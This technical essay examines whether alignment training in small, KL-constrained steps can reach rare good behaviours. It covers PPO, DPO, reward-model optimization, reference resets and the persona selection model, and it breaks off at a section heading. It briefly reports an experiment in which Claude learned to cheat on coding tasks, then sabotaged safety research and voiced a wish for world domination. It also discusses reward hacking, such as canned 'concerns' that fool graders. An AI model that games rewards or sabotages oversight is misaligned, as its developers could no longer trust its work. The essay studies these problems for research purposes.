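# What alignment training in small constrained steps can and cannot reach

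## Small-step training and what it means for a policy to be out of reach

Alignment training adjusts a language model that already writes fluent text so that it behaves as people want, for example by following instructions, telling the truth and refusing dangerous requests. In nearly all of this work, engineers change the model's numerical weights slightly, measure the result and repeat. Many methods also explicitly limit or penalize how far the new model moves from the old one. There are good reasons for these restraints, but can such training produce a good model when the starting model almost never behaves as wanted, or when the models in between are ones that nobody should run?

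A model that flatters its users might praise a weak business plan in 99 responses out of 100 and assess it frankly in the other. Its developers want frankness nearly every time, but they do not want the model to insult people, either during training or at the end of it.

### A language model as a policy

A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It produces a response by repeatedly sampling a token and appending it to the text, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, treated the model as a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the response.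 Training changes the policy only indirectly, by changing the model's weights. Because all the model's behaviours share those weights, a change that makes one response more likely will usually change the probabilities of others too.

### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability the model gives to those responses, token by token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI began its InstructGPT models this way, with about 13,000 prompts and a team of some 40 contractors. Because the examples come from outside the model, the flatterer's developers can put frank assessments into the training data even if the model would never have written one.

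Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on human judgements instead of examples. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which response a person would prefer. The language model then wrote new responses, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made the high-scoring ones more likely. This training made a substantial difference, since the contractors preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to that of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights but none of this training. But in the reinforcement learning stage, the model learns only from responses it happens to produce.

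Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the same training loop but replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, introduced the method under that name. In the usual form, described in *DéjàQ* (2026), the program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against a test suite, then returns a reward of 1 or 0. No such program exists to check whether a business assessment is frank. Much of what researchers know about the reach of this training therefore comes from mathematics and code, and applying it to a model's manners or honesty requires assuming that the findings also hold there.

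Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model and samples no new responses during training. It trains on pairs of responses in which a person has marked one as better. For each response, the method computes the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model in training and its probability under a reference model, usually the starting model. The loss falls as this log ratio for the better response rises relative to that for the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that, under a standard mathematical model of how people choose between two options, this loss has the same ideal solution as RLHF with a penalty for departing from the reference model. DPO is therefore also a constrained method, although its training loop has no explicit penalty.

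### Measuring how far a model has moved

The usual measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average natural logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one, with each outcome weighted by its new probability. The divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose that training turns the flatterer into a model that is frank half the time. Frankness has gone from 0.01 to 0.5 and flattery from 0.99 to 0.5, so the divergence is

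0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.99) ≈ 1.96 − 0.34 ≈ 1.61 nats.

An always-frank model has a divergence of ln(100), or about 4.6 nats, from the same starting model, which is frank once in a hundred responses. If the starting model were frank only once in a million responses, the divergence would be about 13.8 nats. Each tenfold drop in the starting rate of frankness adds about 2.3 nats, so the divergence grows slowly but without limit. If the starting model were never frank, the divergence would be infinite because the calculation would divide by zero.

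KL divergence depends on which model's probabilities weight the outcomes. For the half-frank model, it is 1.61 nats when weighted by the new probabilities and 0.64 when weighted by the old ones. Lambert points out in *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that for this kind of reason KL divergence is not a true distance, though practitioners talk about it as one. The penalty in RLHF normally uses the version weighted by the new policy, which is large when the new policy puts substantial probability where the reference model put very little.

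Real models choose among an astronomical number of responses, and "frank" and "flattering" are two large groups of them. Grouping responses can lower the measured divergence but never raise it, a rule that *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) applies to this kind of grouping. Complete frankness therefore requires a divergence of at least 4.6 nats, and more if the model also changes its vocabulary or its favourite opening phrase.

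### A limit on each step and a charge on the whole journey

Two kinds of restraint go by similar names, and people often confuse them.

A trust region limits how far the policy may move in a single update. The algorithm estimates the effect of a change from responses that the current policy wrote, and the estimate becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from them. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, a method that caps the average KL divergence between the policies before and after an update. The paper proves that, in an idealized form of the algorithm, an update never lowers expected reward. The practical form departs from the conditions of the proof, partly because the penalty that the theory recommends would make the steps very small. Even the ideal guarantee covers only average reward, which can rise while the policy treats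 some users worse.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the successor that needs less computation. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes clipping, which divides the new probability of each sampled action by its old probability and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, clipping at that width averaged 0.82, while the same algorithm with no restraint averaged −0.39, worse than the random policy. According to *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026), PPO-style clipping is still the dominant way to impose a trust region on language models.

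Neither TRPO nor PPO bounds the total distance a policy can move, because the limit on each update applies relative to the policy the previous update produced. In an example from the 2017 paper, the first update on a simulated hopping robot moved the policy by about 0.02 nats. If the flatterer moved by that much at every update, always towards frankness, it would go from one frank response in a hundred to one in two after about seven updates. Those seven steps add up to 0.14 nats, but the end point is 0.64 nats from the start by the same measure, and further updates would still be allowed.

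A KL penalty to a fixed reference model acts on the total instead. Training then maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model),

where β (beta) sets the price of each nat. Ziegler and colleagues used a penalty of this form to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores meant something, and to keep the text coherent and on topic. Policies that they allowed to move further from the original earned more reward and wrote less natural text. Ouyang and colleagues charged the InstructGPT models at every token for departing from the supervised model, in order to curb what they called over-optimization of the reward model: high scores for responses that people would not in fact like.

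Such a penalty can make distant policies score worse than the starting model. Suppose a frank response earns a reward of 1, a flattering one earns 0, and β is 0.1. If the starting model is frank once in a hundred responses, complete frankness incurs a penalty of 0.46, for a net score of 0.54. If it is frank once in a million responses, the penalty is 1.38, and complete frankness scores worse than no training. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy further than 1/β nats from the reference can score better than the reference itself, and extra updates do not change that. The best policy under the penalty has an exact formula, which depends on the starting model's probabilities. The penalty does not set a hard limit on divergence, however. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different divergences, and in some experiments they adjusted β during training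 to hold the divergence near a chosen figure.

A developer can use either restraint without the other. The 2017 PPO paper tests a KL penalty, but it measures distance from the previous policy, which makes it a trust region. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes reasoning training with clipping and no KL term, which the developers removed "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations in 2026 still penalize distance from a reference policy, but in *Lecture 10*, a later part of his teaching material, he describes the penalty disappearing from recipes for models that use tools. His own team tried a small penalty on agents that work in a computer terminal. It made collapses in training less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set β to zero. Some developers keep the penalty but occasionally replace the reference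 model with a recent policy, which is called a reference reset. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that one such system, ProRL, keeps the benefits of the penalty without the loss in performance.

An argument that a KL penalty puts some policy out of reach therefore applies to much of RLHF, but not to a growing share of reasoning and agent training. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which many policies solved a new task, and reinforcement learning tended to settle on ones close to the starting model. Training a model on its own samples therefore appears to limit how far it moves, even without a KL penalty.

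### Four ways to be out of reach

A policy is reachable if a chain of permitted steps leads to it from the starting model within a practical budget. Each intermediate policy in the chain must be acceptable, meaning good enough by some stated standard to exist and act at that point in training. This matters in practice because reinforcement learning must run the intermediate policies to collect their responses, and an agent in training may be running commands on a real computer. The flattering model can fail to become frank in four ways.

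If the starting model gives frank responses zero probability, training with a KL penalty cannot make them possible. As *Potential emergence in LLM agents* notes, the divergence can be finite only if the new policy keeps a zero wherever the reference policy has one. Even without the penalty, a method that learns from the model's own samples cannot reach frank responses, because the model never produces one to reward. Exact zeros are uncommon, since the function that turns a language model's internal scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. They arise mainly when the sampling software discards unlikely tokens or the computer rounds a tiny number down to zero. Supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples gets around these zeros because the model does not have to generate the examples itself.

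A frank response may be possible but so improbable that sampling never finds one within the budget. Researchers use the term coverage for how often a policy produces the wanted responses when sampled. Many current algorithms draw a group of responses to one prompt and compare each reward with the group's average. Suppose a frank response earns 1 and any other response earns 0. If a group contains no frank response, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that group. With groups of 32, the size in the GLM-5 report, a model that is frank once in a million responses would need about 31,000 groups on average to produce one frank response.

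Another difficulty is that clipping, which is meant to keep the model stable, most restricts the unusual tokens from which new behaviour would have to grow. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a rare token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 with a common one whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.8. The first change moves almost no probability, but PPO clips it because the token's probability grows 100-fold. The second moves nearly a fifth of the total probability and can go unclipped. How much this restriction matters for whole behaviours is unsettled. The survey *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) reports that theorists have begun to identify statistical barriers that depend on the base model, so far in simplified settings, and lists extending this work to realistic settings as largely open.

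Training can fail to produce a frank model even if frank responses turn up often enough and a chain of small, acceptable changes leads from flattery to frankness, with a harmless model at every step. Gradient training does not search for such chains. At each point it moves the weights in the direction that raises the objective fastest. Perhaps graders score half-frank responses, which wrap one criticism in four compliments, lower than either pure praise or a straight assessment. The score would then have to fall before it could rise, and the gradient would point back towards praise. Or the model might learn a brisk tone and a stock list of "concerns" that graders mistake for candour, and stop improving because these already earn a high score.

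**Unacceptable intermediate policies.** The last possibility is that every permitted path to frankness passes through a policy that fails the standard. For example, the flatterer might lose its eagerness to please and become contemptuous of users and their plans, then learn to be both frank and kind only after much more training. If the developers refuse to run the contemptuous model, they can't reach the frank and kind one.

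Whether small steps can fail to turn a flattering policy into a frank one depends on what counts as a step. In theory, developers could keep the old policy for most responses, use a frank policy for the rest, and gradually change the proportion. No mixture along the way would be hostile, because neither policy is. Schulman, Levine and colleagues discuss an older scheme of this kind, due to Kakade and Langford, and call such mixtures unwieldy and restrictive in practice. The method also requires a frank policy to mix in, which the developers lack. The mixture isn't clearly acceptable either, since the model could tell one founder the truth and praise the next for the same plan. Ordinary training instead changes one set of shared weights, so small steps can be blocked if making the model less eager to please makes it contemptuous before it makes it candid.

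The four obstacles call for different remedies. A larger sampling budget helps with rarity but not with contempt. A looser penalty lets the policy move further, possibly to the stock list of concerns. Hand-written examples supply behaviour the model would never have sampled, but they do not guarantee that the weights pass only through acceptable states while the model learns it.

People disagree about small-step training partly because they disagree about which of these obstacles are serious. One view is that the starting model determines what training can reach, so reinforcement learning mostly makes existing behaviour more frequent. Another is that enough small steps can reach any good policy, because each step starts from where the last one ended. A third is that some good policies can be reached only through unacceptable ones, so caution at every step can keep training from reaching the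 best policy. Much of the disagreement is factual. It concerns whether training can produce behaviour that the starting model almost never shows, whether gradient training finds a path when one exists, and whether good solutions are connected in weight space. The three views also differ on whether earlier training has effects that later steps cannot remove, and on whether a small step in the policy keeps the model's behaviour acceptable.

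## The view that the starting model fixes what can be reached

On this view, training can make a behaviour more or less common, but it cannot supply one that the starting model lacks or shows too rarely for anyone to find. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example that few people would dispute: reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards seems unlikely to produce advanced reasoning in a model as weak as GPT-2. The paper also reports that current reasoning models trained this way mostly solve problems that their starting models could already solve given enough attempts. The strongest argument for the view starts from the exact formula for the best policy under the KL penalty.

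### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt, score each policy by its expected reward minus the KL penalty, and suppose the new policy is free to give each response any probability. At the best policy, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another must leave the score unchanged, since otherwise a move in one direction or the other would improve it. The following quantity must therefore be the same for every response:

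reward − β × ln(new probability / reference probability).

Solving for the new probability gives

new probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for maximizing under a constraint.

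A response's starting probability is a factor in its final probability, so a response that starts at zero stays there, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Responses with equal rewards also keep their relative frequencies. If the flatterer's rare frank assessments are brusque ten times as often as gentle, and graders reward both kinds equally, the best penalized policy will still give brusque ones ten times as often as gentle ones.

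The formula also limits how much more likely any response can become. With rewards between 0 and 1, the factor exp(reward / β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β). Z is the average of these factors under the reference model, so it is at least 1. A response can therefore become at most exp(1/β) times as likely as it was, which is about 22,000 times when β is 0.1 and about 485 million times when β is 0.05. The same limit applies to bad responses that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

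Suppose a wanted behaviour appears in one response in a million and earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. For rewards of this kind, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, give Z as the starting failure rate plus the starting success rate times exp(1/β). With β at 0.1, that is

Z = 0.999999 + 0.000001 × 22,026 ≈ 1.022,

and the behaviour ends at 0.022 / 1.022, or about 2.2% of responses. With β at 0.05, the same calculation gives 485 / 486, or about 99.8%.

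Halving β makes such a difference because the penalized optimum adds 1/β to the log odds of the behaviour, which start at about −13.8. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.05 increases the amount added from 10 to 20, so the final log odds rise from about −3.8 to about 6.2. The behaviour reaches half of all responses when 1/β is about 13.8, or β is about 0.072.

| Starting rate | Cost of certainty, in nats | Average samples to see it once | Best rate, β = 0.1 | Best rate, β = 0.05 |
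|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 100 | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 10,000 | 68.8% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 13.8 | 1 million | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 20.7 | 1 billion | 0.002% | 32.7% |

Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Lambert gives 0.05 as the fixed value of β in open-instruct, an open codebase for this kind of training, but the percentages in the table would apply there only if rewards also ran from 0 to 1. The percentages also describe the best possible policy under the penalty, which a real training run would still have to find.

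### The price of movement and the price of search

Making the one-in-a-million behaviour certain requires a KL divergence of about 13.8 nats from the starting model, while seeing it once takes about a million samples. If the behaviour were a thousand times rarer, the required divergence would rise by only 6.9 nats, but the search would take a thousand times as long. A developer can also reduce the KL penalty by changing one number in a settings file, but has no equally simple way to shorten the search.

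The chance of seeing at least one success in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate. For the one-in-a-million behaviour, a million samples give a 63% chance and three million give 95%. Lambert shows the record of a reinforcement learning run on a model with 7 billion weights that lasted about a million episodes. A run of that length would have more than a one-in-three chance of never producing the behaviour, assuming that training on everything else left its rate unchanged. With β at 0.05, the best policy shows the behaviour 99.8% of the time, but a run that never samples the behaviour cannot reward it, so search is then the tighter limit.

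In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) proved a limit on how far any algorithm in a certain class can avoid this search. They measure coverage by the largest ratio, over all responses, of a response's probability under the best penalized policy to its probability under the starting model. A high ratio means poor coverage. In the example, the ratio is about 998,000 when β is 0.05 but only about 21,600 when β is 0.1, because the best policy makes little use of the rare behaviour at the higher β.

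An algorithm in this class learns about a response only by sampling it, either from the starting model or from any policy the training could produce. The proof uses a case where one good response is hidden among many poor ones. The algorithm can either draw from the starting model until the good response turns up or try different policies until one happens to favour it, which takes exponentially many attempts in the number of adjustable features. Unless the number of rewards the algorithm requests is at least an eighth of the number of possible responses, the number of samples it needs grows at least in proportion to the smallest of three quantities: the coverage ratio, exp(1/(2β)), and exp(β²d/2), where d is the number of features.

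The theorem's limit applies to computation, not to the amount of feedback. XPO, an earlier algorithm, is designed to find informative responses. The number of reward judgements it needs does not depend on coverage, but Foster and colleagues knew of no efficient way to run it. Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, also needs relatively few judgements, but when coverage is poor it draws many more samples from the starting model. The number of samples grows as a polynomial in the coverage ratio. This may be worthwhile if human judgement is expensive and computing is cheap, but not for a behaviour that appears once in a billion responses.

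This is a worst-case result for a simplified model in which training adjusts only a final linear layer. It rules out a general method that always avoids the search. It does not show that frankness, or any other particular behaviour, is that hard to find in a real model, where the responses that appear may carry information about those that do not.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, reach a similar conclusion about the algorithms that developers use, again for a model with one trainable linear layer. If the starting model gives the correct response with probability α, a form of policy gradient can train it to do so reliably, with a number of reward queries that grows as 1/α. This is practical when α is fairly large. But on prompts where the model does little better than random guessing, α shrinks exponentially with the length of the response, so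 the number of queries can grow exponentially too. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) also constructs a case in which coverage is good at the start but worsens while the reward rises.

More detailed feedback can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that with a process reward, which scores the response after every token, the number of queries grows only linearly with length. Suppose the one-in-a-million behaviour consists of 20 choices in a row, each of which the model gets right half the time. If a grader sees only finished responses, the model needs about a million attempts to produce one success. If the grader checks each choice as the model makes it, the model needs an average of two attempts per choice, or about 40 in all. Foster and colleagues obtain a comparable reduction under an added assumption about the form of the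 best policy.

How rare a behaviour is for the purposes of search therefore depends partly on what the grader can recognize. A grader could plausibly judge a mathematical proof step by step. Judging the flatterer's assessment that way would mean deciding partway through a sentence whether it was still likely to be frank.

### The starting model as a prior

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which gives each possibility a probability before the evidence comes in. It multiplies each probability by a measure of how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that the formula for the best penalized policy has the same form. The starting model is the prior, exp(reward / β) is the weight of the evidence, and the best policy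 is the posterior.

In the one-in-a-million example, the prior odds are 1 to 999,999. With β at 0.1, the evidence from the reward multiplies them by about 22,000, to roughly 1 to 45. The behaviour remains unlikely because its low probability under the starting model outweighs the strong reward.

Korbak and colleagues also show that maximizing the penalized objective is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from the policy to this posterior. Extra training steps can bring the policy closer to the posterior, but they add no evidence and do not change the posterior itself. The posterior changes only if the developers alter the reward, β or the reference model, as they do in a reference reset.

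Korbak and colleagues present this dependence on the starting model as an advantage. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse and argue that it would be undesirable even with a perfect reward, because people want a language model to keep its variety. The penalty preserves variety and fluency by keeping the policy close to the starting model, but this can also preserve the starting model's faults. If that model has learned to praise weak business plans, it is still good evidence of how people write English, but not of how an honest adviser would answer.

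The Bayesian account is exact for the ideal optimum but less certain to hold for real training. Korbak and colleagues call their proposal preliminary and note that there may be no setting of the network's weights that produces the posterior. They also say the account does not explain why reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Some developers don't penalize KL divergence and instead stop training when it reaches a chosen level. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) expresses doubt that the formal result holds in that case, though it also treats such results as only suggestive about practice.

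### The persona selection model

The Bayesian formula concerns the responses to a given prompt. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (February 2026) applies a similar idea to character. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in large amounts of text. To continue a story, a speech or a forum argument, it must learn to simulate the people in it, which Anthropic calls personas. After pretraining alone, a model can serve as a crude assistant if a developer has it continue a document laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Post-training, which covers all later training, makes this Assistant character more knowledgeable and helpful. Anthropic's core claim is that these refinements stay roughly within the space of personas the model already had and do not change the Assistant's basic nature.

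The theory allows for new skills. For instance, no character in the pretraining text knows the format for calling Anthropic's software tools, and the model learns it afterwards as something the Assistant can do. Its claim about what carries over from pretraining mainly concerns personality.

Anthropic's evidence includes an experiment in which its own model, Claude, learned to cheat on coding tasks and then sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. This makes more sense if training selects a character than if it teaches only the behaviour it rewards, since a person who cheats may well be malicious in other ways. When the researchers explicitly asked Claude to cheat during training, cheating no longer implied malice, and the desire for world domination disappeared.

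Research on the internals of models also supports this view. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took versions of a model saved early in pretraining and extracted directions in their internal activity that correspond to character traits. It then used those directions to steer the model after all its later training. They still controlled the same traits, which is good evidence that post-training reuses what pretraining built. It is weaker evidence that post-training could never build a new trait, because the test follows only traits already present in those early versions.

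*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) draws a testable prediction from the theory. If the theory is right, researchers should be able to understand much of a finished assistant's behaviour, or all of it in the strongest version, by examining the pretrained model.

Anthropic does not commit to that version. It is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but it thinks the theory may be incomplete, because post-training might also give a model goals beyond producing plausible text, or an ability to pursue them that isn't part of any persona. The theory may also become less accurate over time. Personas come from pretraining, so longer and more intensive post-training could produce systems that resemble them less. Anthropic notes that post-training already grew substantially in scale during 2025.

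This theory gives more hope for the flatterer than the counts of samples do. Text contains plenty of frank editors, doctors and investors, so the model has probably learned such a character even if it rarely plays one when a founder asks for advice. A modest amount of training might then get the model to play that character on many prompts at once. A character that people have seldom written about is harder to reach. Anthropic suggests adding positive role models for AI to the training data, which would change the starting model so that later training had a better character to select.

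### Staying close without a penalty

When β is zero, the objective depends only on expected reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it then makes no reference to the starting model. The cap of exp(1/β) no longer applies. But on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own samples, still tends to keep the model close to where it started.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) explains this tendency with a simple case. Discarding the failures from a model's sampled responses, while keeping the successes in their original proportions, defines a new policy. Of all the policies that always succeed, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original model. Any other would change the relative frequencies of successful responses without increasing reward. Policy gradient training repeatedly pushes the model towards a reweighted version of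 its own output. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for rewards of 0 or 1 and under idealized conditions, it converges to the successful policy closest to the original model. Those conditions include a convex set of possible policies, meaning roughly that any blend of two permitted policies is also permitted, which neural networks do not guarantee.

Their experiments support the idea in models of moderate size. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of models with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Among models that performed equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their older abilities.

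To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions. Two were on-policy, meaning they learned from the model's own samples, and two learned from outside data. In each pair, one method also pushed the model away from wrong answers. Both on-policy methods reached a given accuracy with less movement from the starting model, whether or not they used wrong answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes the retention of old abilities to on-policy data and finds that an explicit KL penalty does not explain it. In its experiments, supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model being trained generated new examples for each pass through the data, but examples drawn only from the initial model were not enough.

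A further test by Shenfeld and colleagues suggests that reinforcement learning is not uniquely good at preserving old abilities. On a small image-classification task, they could calculate which set of correct labels would change the model least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels preserved more of the model's earlier ability than reinforcement learning did. Forgetting depended on how far the model ended up from its starting point, and well-chosen examples from outside the model can keep that distance small.

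These results concern which solution training selects, and they set no maximum distance from the starting model. In Lambert's million-episode run with β at zero, the divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed. The nearest policy that always shows the one-in-a-million behaviour is still 13.8 nats away, but without a penalty nothing in the objective stops training from going that far. The starting model's remaining influence is on the samples that training learns from.

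## The view that enough small steps can reach any good policy

The cap of exp(1/β) on how much more likely a response can become applies only while the reference model stays fixed. On the optimistic view, when developers reset the reference model or drop the penalty, each step starts from a better policy than the last, so a behaviour that is very rare at first can gradually become common. Supporters of this view can appeal to the algebra of repeated resets, a theorem about how good policies are arranged, and an informal argument that a roughly aligned system helps its developers correct it.

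### What repeated resets do to the odds

Suppose developers train a model to the best policy under the KL penalty, reset the reference model, and train again with the same reward and the same β. Each round multiplies the current probability of every response by exp(reward / β) and rescales the results. These factors accumulate, so after n rounds

final probability = starting probability × exp(n × reward / β) / C,

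where C makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, give this formula and point out that it is also the formula for a single round with β/n in place of β. Twenty rounds at a β of 1 therefore have the same ideal result as one round at 0.05.

Suppose β is 1, a behaviour appears once in a million responses, and the reward is 1 for that behaviour and 0 for everything else. One round of training multiplies the behaviour's odds by e, or about 2.7, so it still appears in fewer than three responses in a million. Further training at this β would not raise that rate while the original reference model stays in place. If the reference is instead reset to the newly trained model after every round, the behaviour becomes more likely than not in the fourteenth round, because e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million.

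| Rounds completed | Share of responses showing the behaviour | Average samples to see it once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1 million |
| 5 | 0.015% | 6,700 |
| 10 | 2.2% | 46 |
| 13 | 30.7% | 3.3 |
| 14 | 54.6% | 1.8 |
| 20 | 99.8% | 1.0 |

After 14 rounds, the policy is about 6.9 nats from the original model. A penalty measured from that model would be 6.9, while the reward is at most 1. If the reference model is reset each round, the penalty covers only the movement since the previous round. The largest of these 14 penalties is 0.12, and they total 0.29.

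In the Bayesian account, each reset turns the last posterior into the new prior, and the next round counts the same reward again as new evidence. Repetition therefore makes a weak preference decisive, even if it is mistaken. If the flatterer's stock list of "concerns" mistakenly gets a reward of 1.1 and a frank assessment gets 1, each round multiplies the probability of the list relative to the assessment by exp(0.1), which compounds to a factor of about 148 after 50 rounds. Resets cannot change the relative frequencies of equally rewarded responses or make a response with zero probability possible.

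### Why the trained reward never falls along this path

The rounds lie on a smooth curve of policies. Write a for n/β and let it grow continuously from zero. As a increases, the log probability of each response changes at a rate equal to its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Responses that are better than average gain probability and the others lose it. The average reward therefore changes at the rate

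average of [(reward − average reward) × reward] = variance of the reward.

The two sides are equal because the differences from the average average to zero. A variance cannot be negative, so the expected reward never falls. It stops rising only when every response the policy still gives earns the same reward.

For rewards of 0 and 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. In the example, the variance starts at about one in a million and rises to a quarter when half of all responses show the behaviour, so most of the visible improvement comes late. A developer watching the average reward would see only 0.022 after ten rounds, and might reasonably have given up by then.

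This calculation assumes that each round finds its exact optimum. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* gives guarantees for gradient training that only approximates the optimum, in a simplified model. Finding the optimum also takes samples, and Shu and colleagues stress that further training on a stored set of responses cannot supply one that sampling missed. Seeing the one-in-a-million behaviour once in each of the 14 rounds takes about 1.6 million samples on average, a million of them in the first round. Resets greatly reduce the number of samples needed after the first success, but not the number needed to reach it.

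Shu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total number of samples, drawing them over successive rounds gives a better chance of finding a rare good response than drawing them all from the starting model. The proof assumes that each round is exact, so each round raises the odds of that response even if it has never been sampled. In a real training run, the odds of a response that has never been sampled can rise only by accident or because it resembles other responses that earned a reward.

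Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the two routes to the same ideal policy. They trained a model with 1 billion weights to summarize Reddit posts, once with a fixed reference and a β of 0.06, and once with a β of 0.3 and the reference reset every 200 steps. A second, larger reward model stood in for people's true preferences. At the point where the formula predicts equal results, the two runs scored roughly the same on the reward used in training, but the run with resets scored much higher on the stand-in for true preferences.

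With the best settings for each method, summaries from the model trained with resets beat human-written ones 78% of the time, against 62% with a fixed reference. Resets also did clearly better on two of the three other models and about the same on the third. Keeping the original reference and lowering β on a matching schedule gave only part of the gain. Ackermann and colleagues think long training within each round settles the policy in regions where small weight changes barely affect the reward, and that the reward model is more accurate there.

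So resets need not amplify a reward model's mistakes as badly as the algebra allows. But their advantage did not carry over to a broader test of instruction following, where they did about as well as an ordinary KL penalty for models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights and somewhat worse at 3 billion. The summarizing models also beat the human-written summaries between 16% and 28% of the time before any reinforcement learning, so the experiment provides little evidence about a behaviour that starts with a probability of one in a million.

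### Good policies form one connected set

The reset formula describes one path for one reward. In *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023) proved that any two policies that reach a given level of expected reward are joined by a continuous path that never drops below that level. This holds for every level of expected reward.

If the starting model and a much better policy both score at least 0.6, then some path between them never scores below 0.6. The theorem therefore rules out a suboptimal local maximum from which every path to the best policies passes through lower scores.

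Zeng and colleagues work with a decision problem that has a finite number of states and actions and runs indefinitely. The score is the average reward per step. In the simplest version, the policy is a table with a separate probability for each action in each state. The proof takes two policies and builds the path between them. Let f₁(s) and f₂(s) be the shares of time that the two policies spend in state s, and let α run from 0 to 1. The blended policy chooses action a in state s with probability

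[α f₁(s) π₁(a | s) + (1 − α) f₂(s) π₂(a | s)] / [α f₁(s) + (1 − α) f₂(s)].

This is a weighted average of the two policies' choices, in which the policy that visits a state more often has more say there.

The weights matter because expected reward is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's reward times its frequency. It is therefore linear in these frequencies, but not in the action probabilities, because an action also changes which states come next.

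The blend is defined so that the state frequencies mix in proportion. Suppose that at some moment the states occur with frequencies α f₁ + (1 − α) f₂. Multiplying these by the blended action probabilities cancels the denominator, so each state-action pair occurs with the same mixture of its frequencies under the two original policies. The environment turns pairs into next states by fixed rules that preserve this mixture, so the next states also occur with frequencies α f₁ + (1 − α) f₂. Under the theorem's assumptions, only one set of frequencies stays unchanged in this way, so these are the blended policy's frequencies. Its expected reward is therefore exactly α times the first policy's plus (1 − α) times the second's, which is never below the smaller of the two.

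Averaging the action probabilities without these weights can fail. Suppose two frank policies write two-sentence assessments, one almost always in English and the other almost always in French. Each would write the second sentence in its own language even if the first were in the other language. Graders give 1 to an assessment in a single language and 0 to a mixture. An equal average of the two policies picks a language independently for each sentence, so about half its assessments are mixed and its reward falls to about 0.5. In the weighted blend, the French policy gets almost all the weight after a French first sentence, because it produces almost all such sentences. The second sentence is therefore almost always in French too, and the same holds for English. Half the assessments are in English and half are in French, so the reward stays near 1.

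### One path for every reward function

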